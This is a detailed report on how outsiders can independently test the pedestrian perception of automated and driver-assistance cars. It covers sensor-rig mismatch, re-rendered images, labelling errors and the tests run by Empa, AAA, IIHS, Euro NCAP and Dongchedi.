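Another method uses failures on the road instead of lists. Suppose a developer collects 200 perception failures from randomly chosen drives and sorts them by cause, and 12 of the causes occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about $12/200$, or 6%. If this share does not fall as the developer adds more drives, the list of causes is still far from complete.

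The result depends on how finely the developer divides the causes. It may count glare as one cause, or count low sun, wet roads and oncoming headlights separately. The failures must also come from a random sample of driving, because a hard test set contains only the causes that someone has already looked for. Outsiders rarely have such a sample, and even a developer's may be too small. If an object appears in one encounter in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 encounters has a 74% chance of containing no example of it.

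## Can outsiders test a perception system they did not build?

An outsider who has collected good test cases still has to run them through the company's software. That software is built for signals from the company's own *rig*, its arrangement of cameras, radars and lidars. If the recordings come from another rig, the company can blame a bad result on the difference in sensors, as it can with any cross-dataset test.

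### The same street from a lower camera

A single camera image contains no distances, so the software has to infer them. On a flat road, one clue is how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. For a camera at height $h$ and an object at distance $d$, the angle is given by

$$\tan\theta=\frac{h}{d}$$

From a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 4.3 degrees below the horizon. From a camera 50 centimetres lower, they appear 2.9 degrees below it. A network that learned to estimate distance from this angle at 1.5 metres, and does not correct for the new height, would detect the pedestrian but place her 30 metres away. If a detection must be within 2 metres of the pedestrian to match, this counts as one missed detection and one false detection.

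Carmakers have the same problem when they want to use one network in several car models. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Mercedes-Benz engineers, simulated a car with two sets of six cameras. One set was positioned as on a typical SUV, and the other imitated a subcompact, with cameras 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The lenses, streets, weather and traffic were identical. Detectors trained on images from one set were significantly less accurate on images from the other.

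Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, rendered the same simulated scenes for 14 camera rigs, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. They also found substantial changes in performance, and propose a way to predict them. Their *Rig Contrastive Distance* pairs each camera on one rig with its best counterpart on the other:

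$$\text{RigCD}=\alpha\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}}C_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|N_A-N_B|}{\max(N_A,N_B)}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is a weighted sum of two cameras' differences in position, direction and field of view, $M$ is the number of pairs, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of cameras. For rigs with six and eight cameras, the last fraction is 0.25. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

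The distance correlated strongly with the change in performance. An outsider who knows only where the company's cameras sit and what they cover could therefore use it to choose a suitable rig before recording anything. But the simulation leaves out differences in colour, exposure and other camera characteristics, so two rigs that are close by this measure may still produce quite different images.

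A tester also cannot assume that a certain type of network will tolerate a new camera rig. Embacher and colleagues found that designs such as BEVFormer, which builds a map-like grid of the surroundings and looks up each grid point in the camera images, were the most robust. But Bader and colleagues warn that the way BEVFormer learns to combine the images can make it more sensitive to a new rig.

Lidar has a similar problem because lidars differ in their number of beams and vertical field of view, which changes how many points land on an object and in what pattern. *GBlobs* (2025) finds that this biases detectors towards the sensor they were trained with. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that performance often drops severely when a detector trained on one vehicle's sensors is used on another's, even if both vehicles drive in the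 same region.

A tester can separate some of these effects by training a second detector. Suppose a detector trained for an SUV has an mAP of 50 on the SUV's recordings and 40 on a subcompact's. If the same design, trained for the subcompact, reaches 47 on the subcompact's recordings, about three of the ten lost points come from the subcompact's poorer view and seven from the mismatch between training and test vehicles. A company's detector that loses far more than ten points on the outsider's data probably has some other weakness. The comparison works only if the company's design resembles one the tester can train.

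Networks that work with any sensor rig would remove much of the obstacle to outside testing. *CoIn3D* (2026) presents a method for transferring camera-based detectors to rigs they were not trained on, and reports strong results on three datasets. But *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes generalisation across sensor layouts as underexplored.

*FlexMap* (2026) presents a network that draws road maps from different sets of cameras. On the nuScenes dataset, the network's mAP stays between 43.1 and 45.3 whether it uses all six cameras, only the front one or only the back one. However, the evaluation compares each camera's output only with what lies in that camera's view. A car with one front camera can therefore score about as well as a car with six, even though it has no information about the road behind it.

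### Five ways to run the test

An outsider can avoid the mismatch by using the company's own car, or reduce it by adapting the data. The five main options differ in cost, realism and the help they require from the company.

| Method | Cost to the tester | Realism | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the whole car | High, for every run | Real sensors, software and brakes | A car, which the tester can buy if it is on sale |
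| Add reference sensors to the car | Higher still | The same, unless the added equipment blocks a sensor | The car and, for a full comparison, its object list |
| Feed recordings into the car's computer | High at first, then low | Real computer, but no test of the sensors | Connectors, signal formats and recordings that fit the rig |
| Re-render scenes for the car's sensors | Mainly computing time | Limited by the quality of the images | Details of the rig and a way to run the software |
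| Have the developer run the tester's data | Low | Depends on the data and on using the same software as the car | The developer's cooperation |

Testing the whole car needs the least cooperation from its developer, but it shows only how the car behaves. *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, describes track tests of a prototype from the start-up Nexyad in the French research project PRISSMA. The testers put mud on the lidar's glass, changed the angle of a parked car and placed a pedestrian next to it, to find the point at which the system failed. The prototype could brake only gently, because its designers wanted it to anticipate hazards rather than make emergency stops. If such a car fails to stop in time, the cause may be its brake settings rather than its perception.

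Reference sensors help separate the two causes. A tester can mount an extra lidar and a precise satellite receiver on the roof to establish when the pedestrian came into view. But the tester needs the car's object list to find out when the car detected her, and companies guard information about what happens between the sensors and the brakes. The dashboard display is a poor substitute because it may not match what the planner receives.

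If the company allows access to the car's computer, the tester can replace the sensors' signals with recorded ones and repeat the same scene for every software version. The recordings must have the right format, timing and calibration, or the computer may report a fault instead of processing the scene. This method does not test the effects of dirty lenses, glare inside a camera or anything else that happens before the signal reaches the computer.

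Other researchers in the same French project, from the computer-science institute Inria and the test-track operator Transpolis, used augmented reality to add virtual road users to a real car's surroundings as it drove. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. They repeated it with a physical pedestrian target, which allows a direct comparison of the two versions.

Having the developer run its software on the tester's data is the cheapest option for the tester and the easiest to manipulate. The tester should at least check that the software is the version installed in the cars, for example by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the program files that change if the files are altered. The developer should hand over this fingerprint before receiving the data, run everything once in the tester's presence, and provide the complete object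 lists so that the tester can calculate the scores. The recordings will still be less useful for a second test, because they will have been on the developer's computers.

### How closely do re-rendered images match real ones?

Re-rendering starts with a recorded drive. A neural network learns a three-dimensional model of the scene from the images, and the tester uses the model to produce images from where the other car's cameras would have been. Embacher and colleagues built such a system to convert entire datasets from the SUV's cameras to the subcompact's. They had simulated both rigs at once, so they could compare the re-rendered images with those from the subcompact's simulated cameras.

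One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared difference in brightness between two images. They measured 28.4 decibels for images from the original camera positions and 25.5 for images from the new ones. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, these values correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 14 levels, so the squared error almost doubles when the camera moves.

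Such averages can hide the errors that affect a detector. For the new viewpoint, two older methods, EmerNeRF and NeuRAD, had similar PSNR values of 24.6 and 25.1. On LPIPS, which matches human judgement of visible differences better than PSNR does, EmerNeRF's error was 0.42 and NeuRAD's was 0.24. The new system's was 0.22. Embacher and colleagues also found that methods like EmerNeRF, which infer what is moving, tended to distort road users when the camera position changed.

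Their own system avoids much of this by modelling each road user separately, but it needs a labelled box around each one. If the labellers overlooked a cyclist, the system may blur her into the background, and if a detector then misses her, the flawed image may be the cause. The system also renders new views only if it can reproduce the original images well enough. A tester who applies the same rule may discard scenes with heavy rain or glare, which a hard test set needs most.

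Using the converted images improved every detector the researchers tried and closed much of the gap between the two rigs. This is good evidence that re-rendering produces useful training data, but weaker evidence that it produces images suitable for testing. A network can learn from thousands of slightly wrong images, whereas a test depends on whether a particular miss would have happened with a real camera. The original images also came from a simulator, so the experiment did not involve real rain, reflections or lens dirt.

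Evidence from real roads is hard to get. Embacher and colleagues knew of no public dataset in which two complete sets of cameras recorded the same drive from different heights. The closest they found, WayveScenes101, has 101 real scenes but only one extra camera, which faces forwards. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Their system takes about 1.5 hours to learn a scene, so one computer processing one scene at a time would need about 53 days for all 850 scenes in their dataset.

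A tester could check re-rendering for a particular car by driving both rigs side by side and comparing the results pedestrian by pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 60 in the re-rendered ones, but only 30 pedestrians are missed in both. The miss rates are close, at 5% and 6%, yet half of the misses in the re-rendered images are artefacts, and the re-rendered test has failed to reveal 20 of the 50 real misses.

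### Errors in the reference data

Whichever method the tester uses, the result is only as accurate as the record of what was really there. Some errors come from comparing views that cover different areas. In the benchmark by Bader and colleagues, the base rig has 179,926 labelled objects with ten cameras and 159,907 with six cameras in the same scenes. A tester who graded the six-camera car against the ten-camera list could count up to about 20,000 extra misses, for objects that barely appear in its images or do not appear at all.

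Hoss argues that whether to count road users that no camera recorded depends on the purpose of the test. Software cannot detect a cyclist who is missing from the recording, so a test of the software should leave her out. A test of the whole perception system might include her, because a blind spot is a real danger. The tester has to choose the rule in advance and publish it.

Small errors in alignment can also make correct detections count as wrong. If the reference sensor's direction is off by one degree, an object 80 metres away shifts by 1.4 metres. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, an oncoming car is misplaced by 2.8 metres when both cars travel at 50 km/h. Under the 2-metre rule, the second error produces both a missed detection and a false one, even if the software located the car perfectly.

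People label data slowly and make mistakes. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (Schalling, Ljungberg and Mohan, 2019) considers human labelling too laborious for large-scale testing and proposes generating the labels by a method whose accuracy testers can measure. Hoss also recommends publishing statistics on label accuracy. But testers need a more accurate reference to measure that accuracy, such as a sample that several people have labelled very carefully.

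Missing labels are a familiar problem in driving datasets, and Kang and colleagues drew attention to them in 2022. It is easy to underestimate how much missing labels affect scores. Suppose a test contains 10,000 pedestrians and the labellers missed 200 of them. Detector A finds 95% of all pedestrians and reports 50 that are not there. Detector B finds 99% and reports 10 that are not there. Both find the unlabelled pedestrians as reliably as the labelled ones.

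| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians found | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Of these, without a label | 190 | 198 |
| Real false detections | 50 | 10 |
| False detections according to the labels | 240 | 208 |
| True precision | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Measured precision | 97.5% | 97.9% |

The labels make 190 of detector A's correct detections look false, so A appears to have almost five times as many false detections as it really has. They also hide most of the difference between the detectors, because B has 80% fewer false detections than A but appears to have only 13% fewer.

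Measured recall is unaffected in this example, because A finds 9,310 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, which is still 95%. In practice, though, labellers tend to overlook people who are small, dark or half hidden, and detectors also miss these people more often. If A found only 100 of the 200 unlabelled pedestrians and 9,400 of the 9,800 labelled ones, its measured recall would be 95.9%, higher than the true 95%.

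A tester can find many of the missing labels by checking each apparent false detection, which for detector A means 240 cases instead of 10,000. To rank the detectors fairly, the tester has to do this for every detector, since checking only A's cases corrects the labels only where A reported something. These checks won't find pedestrians whom the labellers and all the detectors missed.

The opposite error, labeling a pedestrian where there is none, matters most when failures are rare. If one label in 1,000 is wrong in this way, a perfect detector appears to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. A tester who wants to show a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore has to check every apparent miss individually.

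### Empa's test car

The Swiss Federal Roads Office wanted to be able to check automated vehicles regularly and independently of their manufacturers, according to *Vision test for autonomous cars* (Klose, 2021). It helped fund a project at Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, whose researchers compared the idea to the eye test that human drivers must pass. Empa's *Autonomous Mobility* describes the aim as finding out whether sensors have gone "blind" through age or a defect.

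Empa avoided the access problem by buying sensors on the open market and fitting them to a Lexus. *Automated Driving Sensor Testing Vehicle* (Hohl, Milojevic and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of a Mobileye camera with built-in detection software, a Delphi radar and a Velodyne lidar on a small track at the institute. Switzerland's metrology institute, METAS, examined the same sensors in its laboratory.

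In one test, a pedestrian walked from 5 to 50 metres in front of the parked car and back, stopping every 5 metres at marks whose distance the researchers knew. The camera did not provide its images or individual detections, only *tracks*, its record of an object over time. The researchers could not calculate the standard tracking score from these, so they devised a simpler one:

$$\text{tracking ratio}=\frac{\text{total duration of the pedestrian's tracks}}{\text{duration of the test}}$$

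| Conditions | Runs | Camera's tracking ratio | Tracks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny or bright | 7 | 89–100% | 1–3 |
| Rain, dim light | 3 | 95–98% | 3 |
| Light rain, daytime | 1 | 98% | 9 |
| Light rain, early morning | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Fog | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Snowfall | 2 | 91–93% | 15 |

The ratio alone understates the effect of snow. In one of the snowy runs, the 93% consisted of 15 tracks of about 17 seconds each, so the camera kept losing the pedestrian and starting again. The Tempe crash showed how dangerous it can be when software keeps discarding a person's tracking history. The results in fog may be good only because the fog was too thin to matter within 50 metres, and the researchers had no measurement of its density.

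In the early-morning runs, the camera never detected the pedestrian, but it did detect a parked van. The manufacturer states in its documentation that pedestrian detection works only in daylight, and the researchers could not tell whether the minutes after sunrise count as daylight. Without a precise specification, an outsider may find a failure and still be unable to say whether the product fell short of what the manufacturer claimed.

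The camera estimated distances poorly in all conditions, and usually underestimated them. It overestimated the distance to a child-sized dummy beyond 20 metres, probably because the software took the dummy for an adult farther away. In one foggy run, its estimates were consistently about 30% too short. A wrongly set camera height could also cause such an error, so the manufacturer could ask whether the fault lay in its camera or in Empa's installation.

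The radar had the opposite strengths. It measured distance to within about a metre in any weather, but in most runs it followed the pedestrian only about 45% of the time, counting tracks longer than a second. With leaves and dirt on the sensor, this rose to 85%. In a separate test with the dirty radar, its miss rate for a parked van rose from zero to 90% at distances of 40 to 50 metres. The researchers could explain neither result and planned to repeat the tests.

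The laboratory tests were most useful where they confirmed the track results. In both, the lidar failed to register black and dark blue surfaces unless its beam hit them at a right angle, and the radar reported many objects that were not there. Hohl and colleagues concluded that neither the camera nor the radar alone detected pedestrians well enough.

Empa's tests were independent in all three senses, since its researchers collected the data, ran the tests and judged the results. But they tested components, not any manufacturer's perception system for an automated car, which would combine several sensors and use its own software. They also had no images from the camera, so when its performance worsened again at distances below 10 metres, they suspected motion blur but could not check.

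They suggested using the measured miss rates to build realistic sensor models for simulations, and planned further tests with open-source software that they could inspect. *CODEI* (2025) uses a similar approach to choose sensors and software for a self-driving car. It describes each combination of sensor and software by how often it misses objects or detects ones that aren't there, which depends on factors such as distance, object size and light. These rates come from running publicly available detectors on datasets such as nuScenes. This method also works without a manufacturer's permission, but only for software that anyone can download.

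The roads office's need has since become more urgent. According to *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), rules for automated driving came into force in March 2025, and a pilot scheme near Zurich is intended to carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026.

### Networks without an object list

All the comparisons so far assume that the car produces a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end network may not do. Some of these networks, such as SparseDrive, still report objects as an intermediate step, and an outsider can score that output as usual. A good score shows that the network can detect pedestrians, but not that the part that plans the path uses those detections.

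Without an object list, the tester has to rewrite a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian at 80 metres" as "begin to slow early enough for a pedestrian at 80 metres". The French track tests of the Nexyad prototype used this approach, with scenes in which a careful driver would slow down well before an emergency. Inria and Transpolis compared *occupancy grids*, maps that show which areas around the car are occupied but not by what. If the network produces such a grid, the tester can use it in place of the object list, though it does not distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

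Behaviour is ambiguous because a car may slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with the pedestrian. A tester can deal with this by running each scene twice, once with her and once without. In an invented test of 200 such pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Slows without the pedestrian | Does not slow without her |
|---|---|---|
| Slows with the pedestrian | 25 | 165 |
| Does not slow with her | 2 | 8 |

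The car slowed for 190 of the 200 pedestrians, a pass rate of 95%. In 25 of those cases it also slowed when the road was empty, perhaps for a junction, so only 165 of the 200 pairs, or 82.5%, show that the pedestrian made a difference. For those 25, the tester can check whether the car slowed earlier or more sharply when the pedestrian was there.

The pairs are easiest to produce in a simulator. Waymo's generative model and *Dash2Sim* could supply realistic scenes, but these would have the same problems as re-rendered and edited images. Using a dummy on a test track avoids those problems, but each pair takes two real drives.

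A tester with access to the network's internal values can also use *probing*, which means training a second, much smaller network to predict from those values where the pedestrians are. If the small network fails, the large one may have lost the information, or the small one may be too simple to extract it. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the car may not use it to plan its path. The tester can then alter the values that indicate a pedestrian and check whether the planned path changes. Both tests require the developer to give access to the network itself, rather than just an object list.

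## What have independent tests of production cars found?

Most independent tests of production cars need little help from the manufacturer. The testers obtain a car, send a dummy across its path and record whether the car stops. These cars have driver assistance rather than automated driving, but their emergency brakes also depend on detecting pedestrians and predicting where they will go. Some cars that did well in the standard test have hit the dummy when it wore different clothes.

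### How a track test works

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The American motoring organisation AAA describes a typical test in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). A dummy the size of an average man stands on a low, self-propelled platform, 4 metres to the side of the car's path. As the car approaches at 40 km/h (25 mph), the platform accelerates to a walking speed of 5 km/h over the first metre and holds that speed for the other 3. Satellite positioning times the platform so that the middle of the car's bumper will hit the dummy if the car does not brake.

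The dummy takes about 2.2 seconds to walk those 3 metres, and the car travels 24 metres in that time. Hard braking from 40 km/h takes less than 9 metres, so the car has more than a second to detect the dummy and start braking.

The driver keeps steady pressure on the accelerator until the car sounds a warning, then releases it within half a second and does nothing else. AAA's testers discard a run if the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strays more than 10 centimetres from its path. They make at least five valid runs in each condition.

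IIHS, the insurers' research body, rates cars on how well they brake for pedestrians. Its *Front crash prevention* describes three tests. In the daytime test, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. In the two night tests, an adult either walks across the road or stands near the edge of the lane, facing away from traffic. The car approaches at 12 and 25 mph when the pedestrian is crossing, and at 25 and 37 mph when the adult is standing near the edge of the lane. Testers make three runs at each speed, use both low and high beams at night, and award points for the average reduction in speed. NHTSA has also added pedestrian braking to its tests.

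An average speed reduction of 50% can describe two different cars. One slows to half its speed in every run, so it always hits the dummy, but with a quarter of the energy it would have had without braking. The other stops completely in half of the runs and does not react in the rest.

### What braking shows about perception

A car that doesn't brake may have failed to detect the dummy, predicted the wrong path for it, or withheld braking to avoid a false alarm, as Uber's car did in Tempe. The distance at which the car warns the driver helps narrow down the cause. The table shows AAA's results at night, with the car on low beams and the dummy in ordinary clothing. The distances are averages over the runs in which the car responded.

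| Car | Runs with a warning | Distance at warning | Distance at braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 22.3 m | 13.0 m | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 25.5 m | 3.2 m | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 9.5 m | 8.2 m | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 10.8 m | 7.9 m | 4 of 5 |

The Tesla warned earliest but braked last. It had clearly detected something in its path more than 20 metres away, so it braked late because of how Tesla had set the brakes, not because of missed detection. The Accord warned and braked almost at the same time, less than 11 metres from the dummy, whereas by day it had warned at about 18 metres. The car, speed and dummy were the same in both tests, so the most likely explanation is late or missed detection in the dark, although Honda could also have made the system more cautious about warning at night.

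A car can miss the dummy in a test without using its emergency brakes. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes gently when the driver releases the accelerator. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h, and AAA counted the other three runs as avoided collisions. But at the recorded deceleration of 0.2 g, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings in those three runs came 25 to 27 metres from the dummy. The Tesla probably didn't stop in those runs, and missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres because the dummy had just moved out of the way.

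### The dummy in reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey tested whether the things that help human drivers see pedestrians at night also help emergency braking. They used three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three systems used cameras, and two also used radar.

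An adult dummy crossed at a crosswalk from the near or far side of the road as the car approached at 40 km/h. It wore one of four outfits: all black, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints, or all white. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The tests covered all 24 combinations of direction, outfit and lighting with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams, with the dummy in black on an unlit road.

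The researchers made up to three runs in each condition and stopped early if the first two agreed. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Forester in 2% of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
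|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

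Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person quickly, but neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the dummy wearing them. The CR-V also didn't slow for the dummy in the reflective jacket, although at 20 lux it reduced its speed by 39% for the same dummy in black.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. That would be a perception failure, but they could not check this because they lacked access to the cars' object lists. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are "too brittle" for variations in how pedestrians look. The Forester's results show that a car already on sale could handle nearly all of these variations.

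Smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because each percentage averages only four to six runs. For example, the CR-V slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, which may be chance. Half of the low-beam conditions involved reflective clothing, a far larger share than on any ordinary road, so the 84% does not estimate how often a CR-V hits pedestrians at night, just as the miss rate from a test set that is half fog does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving.

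The Forester's one failure was probably worse than IIHS's news release suggests. According to the release, the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but 82% is the average for all the runs with strips at 10 lux. With 53 runs in 26 conditions, the researchers must have made two runs in each condition and a third in one, presumably the one with the failure. That makes five runs across the two conditions with strips at 10 lux. If the car stopped fully in four of them, an average of 82% means that it slowed by only about 10% in the fifth. This also fits the Forester's overall average of 98%, which would have been 99.7% if the car had slowed by 82% in the failed run.

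IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced", the second-highest grade, in a night test where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Test organisations around the world use dummies built to a shared specification so that they can compare results. Kidd and Spivey warn that the shared specification may also encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for that dummy, and recommend that testers vary its clothing.

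### The same four models, six years apart

AAA's earlier tests gave much worse results. According to *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), cars travelling at 20 mph collided 80% of the time when two adults stood alongside the road. At night, the then-current Accord, Camry, Malibu and Model 3 each made four runs towards a crossing adult, and none of them warned the driver or braked in any run.

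AAA repeated the night test in 2025 with newer versions of the same models, and the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. The testers then dressed the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that American road workers wear. The IIHS study had tested reflective strips only on black clothing. The table shows how many of five runs each car completed without hitting the dummy.

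| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the daytime result as 95% avoidance. But at night, the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, and hit it at full speed each time. The totals for all four models obscure this failure and would suggest that the clothing helps slightly.

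The AAA test included so few runs that, on its own, it is weak evidence that the clothing caused the Accord's failure. The car responded in three of its ten night runs, and all three were with ordinary clothing. There would be an 8% chance of that result even if the clothing made no difference. The IIHS results for another Honda make a real effect more plausible. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* also reports an "advanced" night rating for an earlier Accord, the 2022 model, though that test includes runs on high beams.

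Most of AAA's choices favoured the cars. The road was flat and dry, and a dealer recalibrated the sensors before testing on every model except the Tesla, which did not need it. The results therefore don't show how the cars perform in rain or when a sensor has shifted slightly over years of use.

### Euro NCAP's robustness tests

Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, changed its rules in January 2026 to include more of this variation. Euro NCAP (2025) calls the change its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a manufacturer can get a high score by tuning a system to a few fixed test points, without the system performing as well on the road.

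One response is to test more cases. The old test with a braking car ahead had four cases, and the new one has 77, from eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. The manufacturer predicts the results and a laboratory verifies a random selection, so the manufacturer can't know in advance which cases to prepare for. If 8 of the 77 predictions are wrong and the laboratory checks ten, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

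Euro NCAP also adds *robustness layers*, which are small changes to a standard scenario. Five of them concern decision and control, such as a dummy that walks slightly faster. Another eight concern perception:

- a different type of road user or vehicle
- a different appearance, such as dark or reflective clothing
- rain, fog, or dirt and ice on the car
- darkness
- low sun
- glare from another car's headlamps
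- roadside clutter
- changes to what partly hides the road user

In their research for the new rules, Palao and colleagues describe track tests of four unnamed cars with changes of both kinds, including a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress and two pedestrians walking together. Changes in decision and control more often reduced performance. But some cars that had scored highly in the basic test braked much less when there were a few traffic cones along the road or a parked car on the near side.

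The official rating relies much less on track tests for these perception layers. Manufacturers mainly provide their own road data to show that the system remains available, and Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance. Euro NCAP can order a track test for darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and obstruction, but it plans none for clothing, weather or low sun. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect and describe the arrangement as transitional.

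Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the July edition of the rules, has an appendix listing which robustness layers apply to which scenarios. The instructions for laboratories, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), cover the dummy's speed and starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but have no section on clothing, rain or fog. The two main findings from IIHS and AAA were that a change of clothes or darkness can make a car miss a pedestrian. Euro NCAP can itself check the effect of darkness, but it relies on the manufacturer's word about the effect of clothing.

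A car that fails every robustness layer loses only about 10% of the points in the relevant categories, though Euro NCAP expects to raise that share in later versions. Manufacturers also helped choose the test conditions, both in Euro NCAP's working group and in studies. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues), for example, has co-authors who are engineers from Toyota and Volvo. Manufacturers' knowledge makes the tests more practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their cars can pass.

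Palao and colleagues argue that a car buyer gains little from knowing whether perception or braking logic caused a failure. That is reasonable for a star rating, but the rating then doesn't show how well the car perceives the road. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measure how the layers affect the sensors' detection and tracking of objects, not just the braking.

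### Staged accidents on a Chinese motorway

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi closed a motorway to test the driver assistance of 36 cars. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Dongchedi belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and ran the test with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) describes 15 typical accident scenarios on motorways and city streets, with mannequins, mock vehicles and surrounding traffic. The assistance system was driving the car in these tests, unlike in the track tests of emergency braking.

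No car passed every scenario. On the motorway, the Tesla Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six scenarios, while the Denza Z9GT and Aito M9 failed three each and the Xiaomi SU7 passed only one. The city tests put 26 cars through nine scenarios, for 234 runs, according to Davidson (2025), in *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*. The city scenarios included scooters, children and a U-turn, and some cars hit the child mannequins. Tesla again performed best, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

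The widely repeated figure of 216 crashes, which appears in the headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), is wrong. It is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, and the Teslas alone passed ten of those tests. ChinaEVHome counts 183 motorway tests, so some cars apparently did not attempt every scenario.

Each car seems to have had only one attempt at each scenario, which makes the ranking unreliable. If all 36 cars had an equal 50% chance of passing any scenario, about four would pass at least five of the six by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for Tesla's results, since two of its models did equally well and the brand also led the city tests. For most other cars, a difference of one or two passes is little evidence that one car is better than another.

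The critics cited by iChongqing objected to poor control of variables and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or that something had blocked a sensor. If a car's camera was covered, its failure does not show how well it normally perceives the road. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the scenarios tested, not to a system's overall ability. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that HIMA, Huawei's alliance with carmakers, put the word "test" in quotation marks and declined to comment. Tesla, which had the best results, said it did not care about rankings.

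Dongchedi could have settled much of the dispute by repeating the failed runs with the manufacturer's engineers present. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell a weakness in the car from a mistake in staging the test, such as a mock vehicle that moved too late.

### A thousand miles in fair weather

AMCI Testing, a commercial American firm that also certifies cars, tests them in ordinary traffic instead of staged scenes. In July 2026, it reported on more than 1,000 miles in a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches (AMCI Testing, 2026). The firm found that lane positioning and control were strong. It said the system had "dramatically improved" but still made errors, including several route-planning mistakes that AMCI considered unacceptable, especially for a robotaxi.

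A wrong turn may come from the map or the route planner, and usually doesn't mean that the car failed to see something. AMCI's release doesn't include the number of missed objects, driver interventions or errors per mile. Even if the car had made no dangerous perception errors in 1,000 miles, the rule of three would only put their rate below about one per 330 miles, or one every 13 hours at 25 mph.

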